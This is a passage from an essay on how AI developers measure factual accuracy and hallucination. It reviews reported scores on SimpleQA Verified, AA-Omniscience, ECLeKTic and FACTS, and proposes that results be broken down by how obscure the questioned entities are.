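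Anthropic used a wider range of tests for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026. The summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, and rejected false premises 80.0% of the time. Anthropic also tested it in 12 languages with ECLeKTic, a Google dataset whose questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model gave wrong answers to 12.1% of these questions and said it was unsure on 55.2%.

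ECLeKTic is the closest of these to a test of rare entities, because an article in only one language suggests that its subject is obscure. Draetta and colleagues used a similar criterion to define their tail. But a subject may be famous in the one country where people speak that language, and the dataset also tests whether a model can use in one language what it learned in another. The high rate of uncertainty could reflect the rarity of the entities or the difficulty of using knowledge across languages.

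Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It also reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8% on its FACTS suite, which is the plain average of four parts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives a 95% interval for each part, which is good practice. The average hides large differences between the parts. The model scored 69.0% on answers based on a supplied document and 46.1% on questions about images, so its scores on closed-book questions and on questions with web search must average about 80%. The parts divide questions by kind of task, so they don't show how accuracy differs between rare and common entities.

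Other published breakdowns also leave rarity out. Artificial Analysis divides its AA-Omniscience results by field and, for software questions, by programming language. Questions in SimpleQA Verified, by Haas and colleagues, are labelled by topic and type of answer, so the results can show whether a model is worse at sport (12% of the questions) than at politics (18%).

An evaluator could report accuracy by rarity with little extra work, by attaching page views to the entities in those 1,000 questions and using them to divide the questions into three equal groups. Each group would have about 333 questions and a margin of error of at most 5.4 points, small enough to reveal gaps as large as those Braslavski and colleagues found for rivers. Page views would rank the most obscure entities badly, and SimpleQA's questions skew difficult, so the results still wouldn't give error rates for ordinary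 use. But developers already run this test on their new models, and they could publish the three scores without asking any new questions.
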